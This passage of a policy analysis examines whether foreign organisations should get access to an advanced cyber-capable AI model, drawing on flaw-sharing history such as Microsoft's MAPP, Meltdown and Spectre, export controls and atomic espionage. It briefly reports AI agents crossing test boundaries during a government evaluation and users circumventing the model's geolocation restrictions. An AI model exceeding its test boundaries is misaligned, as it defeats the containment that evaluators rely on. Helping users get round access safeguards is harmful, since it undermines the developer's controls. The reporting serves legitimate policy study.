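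These incidents do not show that foreign testers are worse at containment. In its July incident with Mythos 5, AISI deliberately connected the agents to the internet, a risk that Irregular and Anthropic never meant to take. But AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute found the problem during the evaluation. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that, by the institute's own account, it contained the incident within about an hour. Anthropic took months to find the incidents in its own tests.

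### What METR could not publish

A tester that sees more can reach better conclusions, but it also learns more of the developer's secrets. The clearest example concerns METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks in its offices, company computers, and access to internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). The following month, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

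Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say when they relied on redacted material, so it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

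This is better than an ordinary confidentiality agreement, under which readers might not know that anything was missing. But readers still can't judge the evidence, and METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read the same documents differently. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, made a similar point when she said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. People outside Anthropic can't repeat tests on data that is withheld from them.

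The access was still useful. Anthropic also showed METR a private version of its August risk report, and METR disagreed with part of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full assessment on 27 November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing the risk of helping other developers. He accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish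 the material, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is sound, but Anthropic would still have to trust the committee. It would have little recourse if a member of parliament revealed the contents in a debate, because parliamentary privilege protects what members say there. METR's staff, by contrast, work on Anthropic's computers under a contract with the company.

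A foreign testing institute could accept similar terms and send its staff to work in the developer's office. This would reduce the risk of leaked documents, but it might create a legal problem. A model's answers probably do not count as an export, but letting a British evaluator read internal research notes in San Francisco could be the kind of technology transfer that US export law has always covered. Foreign testers may therefore find it easiest to get access to the model's answers alone, which is the access they would learn the least from.

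### Home-state compulsion

The most serious argument against foreign members is that even an honest, competent and well-protected firm may have to tell its government what it knows. Suppose a Chinese security company in a testing group finds a flaw in a router that American hospitals use. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a separate 2021 rule requires companies to report flaws in their own network products to a ministry within two days. If officials ask about the router, the company cannot lawfully refuse to answer. It may also have to keep the request secret, in which case the developer would not know about the leak.

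Better vetting of the company would not help, because the company has done nothing wrong. Hosted access would not help much either, because the government does not need the model's files if it can read the findings or tell the company's staff what to look for next.

Allied governments have similar powers, within tighter limits. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 and Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 let officials demand technical help from companies, and they restrict what the companies may say about it. American companies also receive secret orders from their own government. A rule that excluded every firm that a government can compel to help would leave the group with no members.

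Anyone who uses this argument therefore has to say what a particular government would gain and how it would use it. The United States already has the models (the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April), so it would gain little by questioning an American member. Britain is in a similar position through AISI. If it forced a British bank to hand over its results, it would learn mainly about that bank's weaknesses, which its financial regulators probably have a right to know about. A government that has no access and is known to attack foreign networks would gain far more. The argument is strong against a Chinese security company but weak against a Norwegian power company that examines only its own equipment.

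The risk of compulsion also applies to some American members. Several of Glasswing's launch partners have offices in China, where local law binds their staff and local officials can pressure them. JPMorganChase may have considered this, and not only export rules, when it blocked its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models. A developer that wants to prevent compulsion needs to check where each user works as well as where the company is headquartered.

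### Vetting and legal remedies abroad

An American developer can check an American applicant by reading its filings, talking to its previous clients and asking US agencies whether they have concerns. For a firm in Vietnam or Turkey, the documents may be in a language the developer's staff don't read, and the local government may not share what it knows. The developer is also less likely to catch a false answer about staff background checks.

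Leaks by foreign members are also harder to punish. If an employee of a company in Texas sold a list of unpatched flaws, the developer could sue in an American court and prosecutors could bring charges. Russia and China would not extradite a citizen who did the same. American judgments have no automatic force in other countries, even friendly ones, so the developer might have to argue its case again before a foreign judge.

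A developer can solve part of this with a better contract. It can require disputes to go to arbitration, since more than 170 countries have agreed under the New York Convention to enforce arbitrators' awards. It can also require a foreign group to sign through an American subsidiary with assets a court could seize. These terms work well for large companies from Germany, Japan or South Korea, but less well for a six-person firm in Nairobi with no subsidiary and few assets anywhere.

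No court can make a leaked flaw secret again. Legal remedies help mainly by deterring leaks, and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter an intruder who steals a member's login or a government that gives its own firms orders. The developer can close an account in minutes, whatever country the member is in, so for unauthorised use, at least, its technical controls matter more than the courts.

### Help to competitors

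A member could use its access to build a rival product. It might distil the model, or learn which tasks the model does well and aim its own research at those. If the member is foreign, its government may see this as a way to catch up with American developers.

Glasswing's membership makes it hard to treat competitive risk as a reason to exclude foreign firms in general. Google, a launch partner, develops models that compete directly with Anthropic's, and Amazon and Microsoft also build their own. Anthropic evidently decided that contracts and monitoring gave it enough protection, or that it needed these companies too much to leave them out. A Brazilian electricity company that has never trained a large model is a smaller competitive threat than any of them.

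The METR redactions support the same conclusion. Anthropic withheld its research evidence from the public because it might help any other developer, in any country. National competition does matter after a breach of contract. An American rival that distilled Mythos 5 would face a lawsuit in a court whose orders it had to obey, and a laboratory in Beijing probably would not. This is a good reason to keep out firms in countries where the developer can't enforce its terms, if they train large models or are owned by firms that do.

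### The fear of Chinese and Russian military intelligence

The US government's stated reason for the June ban was diversion, which in export control means that something reaches a user the exporter didn't intend. In a letter to Anthropic obtained by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the two models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*).

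Lutnick had a plausible danger in mind. An intelligence service could recruit an employee at a member company, take over the company's account, or set up a respectable-looking firm in a third country and apply to join. The service would value a model that finds thousands of serious flaws, and hosted access would not stop it from saving the results.

The danger could also explain why he didn't limit the ban to Chinese and Russian citizens. A rule that named only two countries would have been easy to evade by pretending to be in a third. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that startups, researchers and enthusiasts in China have spent the past year finding ways around Anthropic's block on the country. When Fable 5 came out in June, Chinese social media quickly filled with posts from people who had tried it.

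This argument is fair for a public product such as Fable 5 but much weaker for a testing group, because Anthropic could have asked each vetted member to list its users. Reuters reported that Lutnick was also concerned about what foreign intelligence services might do. Nobody has publicly identified a foreign Glasswing member that passed anything to China or Russia.

### Whether Chinese organisations asked to join

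Anthropic has not published the requests it turned down, so outsiders can't tell how many came from Chinese organisations. Its country and ownership rules would have excluded those organisations anyway.

The workarounds for Fable 5 show that there was clear demand in China. But those users got only the public model, with its strong safeguards, and only for a few days, so their success is weak evidence of whether they could have reached Mythos 5. It does show that excluding a country's firms from a testing group will not keep its people away from the developer's other models, and that a developer should not rely on an applicant's apparent location.

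Keeping Chinese firms out also means that some flaws may go unreported. A Chinese bank that runs the same open-source software as an American one could use Mythos to find flaws that affect both. For most kinds of Chinese firm, this loss is probably worth accepting, because the firm's government could demand the findings before anyone had fixed the flaws, and the developer would have almost no way of noticing or responding.

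### What the April breach says about nationality

Critics of nationality rules can point out that the one publicly known case of unauthorised use in Glasswing began with someone at a contractor and had no reported connection with a foreign member. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that controlled release had failed "at its weakest link". On this view, a developer should focus on logins, suppliers and the number of users, because a firm's carefulness affects the risk more than its nationality does.

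The case supports part of this. It shows that restricting membership to trusted companies is not enough, since the users got in without belonging to any of them. It also shows that a developer's own suppliers need the same scrutiny as its members. The July incidents slightly strengthen the point about suppliers, because that problem also arose between Anthropic and a company it had hired to run tests. Banning every foreign member in April would not have made the unauthorised use or the attacks in the Irregular tests any less likely.

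The breach does not show that nationality is irrelevant. Hardly any foreign organisations are known to have had Mythos Preview in April, so a breach through a foreign member was unlikely, however risky such members might be. Comparing foreign and domestic members would require the number of leaks per member, or per user, in each group over the same period. Anthropic has not published these figures, and the news reports do not give the nationality of the contractor or of the people in the forum, some of whom may have been foreign.

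The case is also unrepresentative in a way that favours the critics. These users wanted to try a new model and were willing to show it to a reporter. An intelligence service that had obtained unpatched flaws through a member would keep quiet and use them sparingly. Public breaches will therefore mostly involve amateurs and careless contractors, whether or not spies are also getting in. Home governments might often compel members to share what they have, without leaving any trace a developer would see.

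So the April breach is good evidence for stricter control of contractors and accounts, but hardly any evidence about compulsion. A developer can learn something from a firm's nationality about which government can give it orders and which courts can punish it, but almost nothing about whether its staff share passwords, its suppliers are careful, or anyone reads the logs. The developer has to check those things firm by firm, for American and foreign firms alike.

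## What software security learned from sharing secrets across borders

Project Glasswing has existed for only eight months, which is too short to show how often its members leak. Software and chip companies have been telling foreign firms about unpatched flaws for much longer. Microsoft has done so every month since 2008 and once traced a leak to a Chinese member of its program. Intel reportedly told Chinese companies about flaws in its processors before the US government knew. Governments have also tried to control hacking tools through export law, and they had to rewrite the rules when security researchers objected.

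### How Microsoft's advance warnings work

Microsoft releases most of its security patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack customers who have not yet installed the patch. The makers of antivirus and similar products once had to make the same comparison before they could block these attacks. Van Horenbeeck explained in *Inside the MAPP program* (2012) that they started at a disadvantage because it is hard to recognise an attack without knowing exactly what triggers the flaw.

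Since October 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given such firms details of flaws in advance. Members receive a technical description of each flaw and a method for spotting files or network traffic that exploit it. Some also receive a proof of concept, a sample that triggers the flaw without doing further damage, to test their products. Members may not release their protection before Microsoft releases the patch.

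Microsoft now divides members into four tiers.

| Tier | Notice before the patch | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, without proofs of concept | Firms that must report flaws to others under a law or policy |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Firms with no such duty |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced firms that share data on threats |
| Validate | By invitation, period not stated | Highly trusted firms that test Microsoft's guidance |

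Some members used to receive vulnerability details earlier. In 2025 the first details went out two weeks before the patch, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*.

Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, show that they can protect Microsoft's data, and disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties. They must sell products that protect Microsoft's customers, and they may not make attack tools, including tools for penetration testing. Members must also send Microsoft a report 30 days after each release, listing the flaws they protected customers against. Anthropic could require a similar report to fill the gap in its figures on Glasswing patches.

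### One confirmed leak and two suspected ones

On 13 March 2012, Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer over a network. Two days later it learned that code for crashing unpatched machines was circulating publicly. In *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012), Wee acknowledged for Microsoft that the code appeared to match what MAPP members had received. Someone had evidently passed on Microsoft's own file. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had discovered the flaw, found that the leaked program had a compilation date of November 2011 and a label referring to Microsoft's security team, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Slams Windows Exploit Code Disclosure*.

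In May 2012, Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement (Wee, *MAPP Update*, 2012). Microsoft would not say what DPTech had done or how it had identified the firm (Network Computing, *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*). No other member is publicly known to have leaked.

The evidence of a leak is much weaker for Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Microsoft told MAPP's top tier about a critical flaw around 18 February 2021 and released a patch on 2 March. Attackers compromised more than 60,000 email systems, many of them over the last weekend of February. In April, TechCentral carried a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was investigating at least two Chinese members of MAPP. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and Microsoft has never announced that it found a leak.

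A MAPP leak cannot have started the Exchange attacks, because the security company Volexity traced them back to January, weeks before Microsoft told members about the flaw. A leak could explain why the attacks multiplied just before the patch, but the attackers may instead have guessed that a patch was coming and hurried to use the flaw while it still worked.

The timing of the attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, is more suspicious. A Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in it at a hacking competition in Berlin in May 2025, and Microsoft planned a patch for 8 July. MAPP members received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The attacks began on 7 July and eventually reached more than 400 organisations, including the agency that looks after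 America's nuclear weapons. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws from researchers, thought someone in MAPP had most likely used the notices to build the attack.

Microsoft blamed hackers based in China, which is different from blaming a Chinese member. Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* includes another researcher's suggestion that the attackers found the flaw themselves, perhaps with help from AI. Some later attacks used new flaws that got around the July patch, and Microsoft had sent members no guidance on those flaws. A leak could plausibly explain the first day's attacks, but it cannot directly explain the whole campaign.

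### China's 2021 reporting rule

Chinese members have drawn suspicion partly because of a rule that three Chinese government bodies published in July 2021. Since that September, companies have had to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish details before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's maker and the ministry, and they may not publish code that shows how to exploit a flaw.

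Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand* that the ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency response centre. The centre runs its own database, whose partners include a company that has worked for the military and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. A report that a firm files to get a product fixed can therefore reach people who attack foreign networks, possibly before a patch exists.

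The rule clearly covers flaws in a company's own products, but it is less clear whether it covers flaws in other companies' software. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba told the maintainers of Log4j, a component of many business programs, about an extremely serious flaw. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, apparently because Alibaba had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) could not establish whether the ministry had relied on the new rule or on a contract. Either way, other Chinese firms had reason to report more than the rule's text requires.

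The rule also bars Chinese firms from disclosing unpublished flaws to any foreign organisation except the maker of the affected product. A Chinese member of an AI testing group could therefore warn Cisco about a flaw in a Cisco router, but it might break Chinese law by telling the American developer whose model found the flaw. Anthropic would have trouble counting such a member's findings and even more trouble checking them.

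Some firms had commercial reasons to share as well. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) identified 19 Chinese companies among about 100 MAPP members. Twelve of them also supported a separate flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security. Ten belonged to its top tier, whose members must supply at least 20 flaws a year, including at least three critical ones. There is no public evidence that any of the ten used Microsoft's information to meet this quota.

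It is hard to measure how much the rule has helped Chinese hackers. Microsoft reported in 2022 that they were using more zero-days, and it thought the rule was a likely cause, though Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The DPTech leak and the Exchange attacks both came before the rule, so it cannot explain either.

### Microsoft's response in 2025

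Until July 2025, Microsoft gave Chinese members at least 24 hours' notice before releasing a patch. That month, it stopped sending proofs of concept to members in countries where firms must report flaws to the government. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that these members would get only a general written description, at the same time as the patch. Microsoft's current rules give them the description six hours before the patch.

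*Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the American think tank FDD, took Microsoft's decision as apparent confirmation that Beijing was passing MAPP information to hackers. Microsoft did not say that. Its spokesman said there were "multiple working theories" about the SharePoint attacks and did not reveal what the company's investigation had found. The change was sensible even if nobody had leaked anything, because a working sample saves an attacker far more effort than a general description does.

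Microsoft did not expel the Chinese firms. Their products protect Microsoft's customers in China, and members also send Microsoft data on attacks. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that having Chinese partners gave the United States a better view of what China could do. Microsoft also wants to keep selling in China, although the country provides less than 2% of its revenue.

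### A rough leak rate

MAPP has run long enough to allow a rough estimate of how often members leak. The estimate is the number of firms that leaked divided by the number of member-years (one member-year is one firm belonging for one year). Three membership figures are public: 65 in July 2010, from Microsoft (2010); 81 in April 2021; and about 100 in the summer of 2025. The table is based on steady growth between these dates and, for lack of an earlier figure, a constant membership of 65 from the start until July 2010.

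| Period | Years | Average members | Member-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 to July 2010 | 1.75 | 65 | 114 |
| July 2010 to April 2021 | 10.75 | 73 | 785 |
| April 2021 to August 2025 | 4.3 | 90 | 387 |
| Total | 16.8 | | 1,286 |

One confirmed leaker in about 1,300 member-years is a rate of 0.08% a year. If the two firms that Microsoft investigated in 2021 had leaked, and one more had done so in 2025, the rate would be about 0.3%. A group of 200 organisations, roughly the size of Glasswing in June, would have one leaking member every six or seven years at the lower rate and one about every 20 months at the higher rate. Because there is only one confirmed case, the confirmed rate is very uncertain, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 230 a year.

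The confirmed rate is best read as a lower bound. Microsoft learned of the 2012 leak because someone posted the code online with Microsoft's label still inside. A member that quietly gave the same file to an intelligence service would have left no such evidence. Microsoft also says some of its steps to prevent misuse are confidential, so it may have removed other members without announcing it. A former member told Bloomberg that Microsoft's information might reach members' governments "with some frequency". The rate also counts firms rather than leaks, so a firm that leaked every month for five years would count once.

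The figures are weak evidence on whether Chinese members leak more often. If an average of 12 members a year were Chinese, which fits the few published counts, they would account for about 200 of the 1,300 member-years. Even if every member were equally likely to leak, there would be about a one in six chance that the only confirmed leaker was Chinese. Adding the suspected cases would make Chinese firms look much worse, but investigators suspected those firms partly because the attackers were Chinese, so using those cases as evidence about nationality would be circular.

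### Applying Microsoft's rules to AI testing groups

Microsoft's most useful idea is to sort firms by their legal duties rather than by nationality alone. Applicants must say whether they are required to report flaws to anyone, and those that are receive less information, later. This directly addresses the risk that a government will force a firm to share what it learns, and Microsoft can keep the firm as a member without having to trust that government.

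But a developer would need to define the duty carefully, because asking only about "mandatory reporting" could put a German manufacturer in the same category as a Chinese one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, also requires manufacturers to report certain flaws to authorities within 24 hours, starting in September 2026. It covers only flaws in their own products that attackers are already exploiting, so European governments get far less information than Beijing gets under the Chinese rule.

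Microsoft's methods for tracing leaks would only partly work for AI developers. Microsoft has sometimes hidden watermarks in the code it sends to members so that it can trace a leaked copy to the member that received it. An AI developer could do the same with the flaw reports it distributes, but it could not easily mark a flaw that a member finds with the model, because the member can write its own description. However, a developer that hosts the model can record members' prompts and the model's outputs, while Microsoft cannot see what members do with a file after sending it.

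The biggest difference is how long a leak remains useful. MAPP members learn of a flaw between six hours and two weeks before the patch, while a Glasswing member may know about one for 90 days. A MAPP leak loses value as customers install the patch, though Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* reported in November 2026 that 38% of critical exposures remained unpatched for more than five days. But someone with a stolen Mythos login can look for new flaws every day until the developer notices. MAPP's record may therefore be a fair starting point for estimating how often members break their promises, but it will understate the damage when they do.

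### The secret of Meltdown and Spectre

Microsoft already has a patch when it warns most MAPP members of a flaw. But a few companies had to keep Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws, secret for months while they worked out how to repair almost every modern computer.

To save time, processors predict which instructions will come next and start running them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can measure how fast it reads different pieces of data and infer what the processor accessed, which may include passwords the program should never see. Meltdown let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory this way, and Spectre let them make other programs leak their own. The flaws particularly worried cloud companies because many of their customers share the same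 machines.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | A Google researcher identifies the flaws, and Google tells the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm |
| 29 November 2017 | Intel briefs computer makers under a non-disclosure agreement, according to a leaked memo |
| 26 December 2017 | An AMD engineer gives a strong hint about the flaws on a public mailing list |
| 2 January 2018 | The Register reports that a serious processor flaw exists |
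| 3 January 2018 | Intel and the researchers go public |
| 9 January 2018 | Planned announcement |

Microsoft, Amazon and Apple also knew before the public did. *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business, said that two Chinese companies did too. Lenovo confirmed that it had worked on the problem before 3 January. A source familiar with the matter said Alibaba had also been told early, but its spokeswoman would not say when Intel had told it. The leaked memo, also mentioned in Paganini's *Intel reportedly alerted Chinese companies before US Government about Meltdown and Spectre* (2018), suggests that computer makers had about five weeks' notice, but does not show when Lenovo was told.

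The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news on 3 January. The National Security Agency had not known either, according to the White House's top cybersecurity official. Intel said it had planned to tell the government before 9 January, but the news broke early. When a congressional committee asked the companies why none had told the government, most cited their non-disclosure agreements, according to Pub K Group.

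Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, called it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew about Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners, but he was inferring this from the government's routine monitoring of such communications. Alibaba said the idea that it had informed the authorities was baseless, and researchers found no evidence that anyone had misused the information.

The secret came out through the repairs, and none of the companies Intel told is known to have leaked it. Volunteers and company engineers develop Linux in public, and in late 2017 they were rushing through a major change that separated the operating system's memory from that of ordinary programs. The change slowed computers down, so outsiders wondered why it was urgent. On 26 December, an AMD engineer asked the developers to exempt AMD's chips because they did not make a certain kind of early memory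 access, from which readers could infer that Intel's chips did.

AI testing groups face the same problem when they repair open-source software. Anthropic can keep its report private, but anyone can read the maintainer's patch, and attackers can use a model to work backwards from it to the flaw. Outsiders may also learn where to look from a burst of changes to one component. Releasing the patch and the warning together, soon after the patch is written, helps more than banning foreign members, which would not stop outsiders from studying public changes.

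The case also supports choosing members for what they can repair. Intel needed Lenovo to prepare updates for Lenovo's computers, regardless of its nationality, and excluding it would have left many American customers exposed. Keeping the group small hurt companies outside it, such as Joyent, an American cloud provider whose technology chief complained that others had a six-month lead. The Department of Homeland Security, which had no time to prepare, first pointed people to advice that only a new processor would fully remove the flaws.

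Two things have changed since then. Alibaba would now have to consider the 2021 rule and its punishment over Log4j before keeping such a secret from Beijing. Under the executive order of June 2026, the US government is likely to be among the first to know about a dangerous AI model.

The comparison is limited because Intel and its partners were repairing two known families of flaws, and it was fairly obvious which companies made the affected products. A testing group searches for flaws that nobody has found yet, so a developer often has to choose the group's members before it knows whose help it will need.

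### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Companies decided whom to tell about Meltdown and the flaws shared through MAPP. Governments have made a similar decision about some hacking tools through export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a 1996 agreement on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. It has 42 members, including the United States, Russia and most of the EU, but not China. Members agree on the control lists by consensus and apply them through their own laws.

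In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added export controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that companies such as Britain's Gamma and Italy's Hacking Team had sold spying tools to repressive governments. The term covers software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that also extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The new controls applied to the systems and programs used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not to the intrusion software itself.

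Security researchers said this described much of their work. To convince a company that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit that gets past the computer's protections and makes a program run instructions from outside. An explanation of how to write such an exploit could count as controlled technology. Published information was exempt, so researchers had a perverse incentive to tell the whole world how to exploit a flaw, because privately telling a foreign manufacturer might require a licence.

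The Commerce Department first proposed rules for applying the controls in May 2015. It planned to require a licence for every destination except Canada, and generally to refuse licences for products that included or supported zero-day exploits. Google objected that it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because its security staff worked in many countries and discussed flaws with one another every day. Commerce received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. That autumn, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking competition in Tokyo because it could not be sure how to comply with Japan's version of the controls.

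Meanwhile, the companies that had prompted the controls could still get permission to sell. Italy gave Hacking Team, a leading spyware company, a general export licence and revoked it only in 2016. The early results were therefore poor, because defenders feared breaking the law and Hacking Team remained in business.

The United States renegotiated with the other members, and in December 2017 they agreed on two exemptions from the controls on technology. The first covers vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. The second covers cyber incident response, which means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. Members also narrowed the controls on software to programs used for the "command and control" of intrusion software, excluding ordinary updates.

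### Sorting recipients by country and purpose

The US Commerce Department published its revised rule in October 2021, and the rule took effect in March 2022. It requires licences for many exports of hacking tools but includes a broad exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. Whether an exporter can use the exception depends on where the recipient is, whether the recipient is part of a government, and what the recipient will do with the tool. The table gives simplified examples.

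| Recipient | Can an exporter use the exception? |
|---|---|
| A private company in Australia or Germany | Yes |
| A privately owned bank, insurer or hospital in China | Yes |
| A private security company in China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| A government agency in China | No, in most cases |
| Anyone in Iran or North Korea | No |

In every case, the exporter loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission. Commerce kept the restriction on governments even though Microsoft warned that it would discourage cooperation with foreign researchers, since a company would have to find out whether each one was working for a government.

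The exception is much more precise than the June 2026 export order, which barred every foreign national. The exception generally allows a Chinese citizen at an American company to work with these tools, unless that person is acting for a government. The Commerce Department therefore already had a model for a narrower rule that would have let an Australian power company continue while stopping a Chinese ministry.

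The exemptions may also matter if a court accepts Rozenshtein's argument that an AI model's answer can itself be an export. The 2017 exemption for vulnerability disclosure should still protect a foreign member that sent the answer to the software's maker to get a flaw repaired, but it would not protect a member that kept a working exploit for later use.

Purpose is harder to judge for access to a model than for a single shipment. An exporter sends a known tool to a known customer for a stated job, but a bank that gets access to Mythos to check its payment system could use the same account the next day to study a rival's. A developer running a testing group would therefore have to apply the purpose test to each request, which is roughly what its safeguards and monitoring are already meant to do.

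A developer can still enforce such a test better than an exporter can, since a company that sells a hacking tool to a bank in Shanghai may never learn how the bank uses it. But once a member has copied an exploit, the developer depends on the member's honesty and on the government the member answers to, as Microsoft did with DPTech.

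## What nuclear and biological research learned from restricted sharing

A leaked bomb design can stay useful for decades, much longer than a leaked software flaw. Governments have therefore tried much harder to control who learns nuclear secrets and, more recently, how to make a virus more contagious. They faced problems that Microsoft's program never did, such as an ally that built its own bomb after losing access to nuclear secrets.

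### Klaus Fuchs and the atomic bomb

Britain was initially ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. In spring 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, explained in a short memorandum how a moderate amount of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, could make an extremely powerful explosive. Lee (2022) argues in *Crucial?* that the memorandum let British and American scientists discuss the subject as equals.

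The historian Andrew Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, describes how Britain lost that position. Britain decided in 1941 to build a bomb and showed little interest when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, and the Americans had become reluctant to collaborate, while wartime Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. In August 1943 the two governments agreed at Quebec to pool their work, to tell no other country about it, and not to use the bomb without each other's consent.

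Klaus Fuchs was one of the scientists Britain sent to the Manhattan Project. He was a German communist who had fled the Nazis in 1933 and later became a British citizen. Britain cleared him for its own bomb project in 1941, and late that year he offered the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. When he joined the Manhattan Project, British officials assured the Americans that he could be trusted, and the Americans did not inquire further.

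Klaus Fuchs developed many of the designs, equations and techniques behind the first atomic bombs, according to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by MI5, Britain's domestic security service. He also passed what he knew to Harry Gold, an American who worked for Soviet intelligence. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Brown thinks Fuchs's information explains much of how it did so, although Soviet scientists also had other sources.

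Ordinary vetting never caught Fuchs. After he returned to Britain in 1946, MI5 reviewed his record, including old allegations of communist activity, and found nothing incriminating. American codebreakers exposed him by deciphering Soviet messages about his meetings with Gold. MI5 then intercepted his letters and telephone calls from July 1949 and again found nothing. He confessed in January 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. A developer that relies on an allied government to vet a foreign applicant risks the same mistakes and is unlikely to have codebreakers who could discover them.

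If the United States had refused all British scientists, it would have kept Fuchs out but lost their work, and it would still have had spies. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023) describes Clarence Hiskey, a Manhattan Project chemist who dealt with a Soviet military intelligence officer. American security officials knew about both men but worried that arresting them would draw attention to the bomb before its first use. An AI developer could face a similar choice, because publicly accusing a member of leaking flaws may tell attackers that the flaws exist.

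Fuchs's motive also matters for deciding whom to admit. He spied because he believed the Soviet Union had a right to know about the bomb, not because his own government ordered him to. Dick White, a later head of MI5, thought Fuchs was angry that Britain and America were hiding it from an ally. A check on which government can give a member orders would have missed him. It would also miss an engineer who thinks an AI company has unfairly excluded some country and decides to correct this alone.

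Fuchs learned how to build the bomb because he helped to build it. An evaluator who reads an AI developer's internal research is in a similar position, but a bank that sends its code to a hosted model is not.

### The McMahon Act and Britain's own bomb

The United States stopped sharing nuclear information with Britain three and a half years before Fuchs's spying became public. In August 1946, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act. It restricted civilian as well as military information, and people who passed on restricted data could face the death penalty.

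Another spy case did influence the Act. Senator McMahon's original bill had allowed some international exchange of scientific information. In February 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, the public learned of a large Soviet spy network in Canada. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the project's Montreal laboratory, later went to prison. Congress changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

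The Act restricted Britain's access, but the US Atomic Energy Commission still cleared Fuchs for another visit in November 1947, again after a British request. He had already passed on the wartime designs by then, so excluding his country could not undo the leak.

Britain could still bargain, because under the wartime agreements it received half the uranium from the Congo, which the American programme badly needed, and could veto American use of the bomb. In 1948 it gave up the veto and some of the uranium in return for limited technical information. After the Soviet test, British officials asked for complete collaboration. Brown considers the chance of a joint programme already small by then, and Fuchs's exposure in February 1950 ended it.

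Government historians see less damage than Brown does. History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2020) notes that the United States suspended its atomic talks with Britain and Canada, but argues that the basis of cooperation survived. Both accounts can be right if "cooperation" refers to the whole alliance, since the countries kept sharing intelligence. Brown's harsher view fits the sharing of bomb designs better. Dean Acheson, then US secretary of state, recalled that the talks went into a "deep freezer" and did not come out while he was in office.

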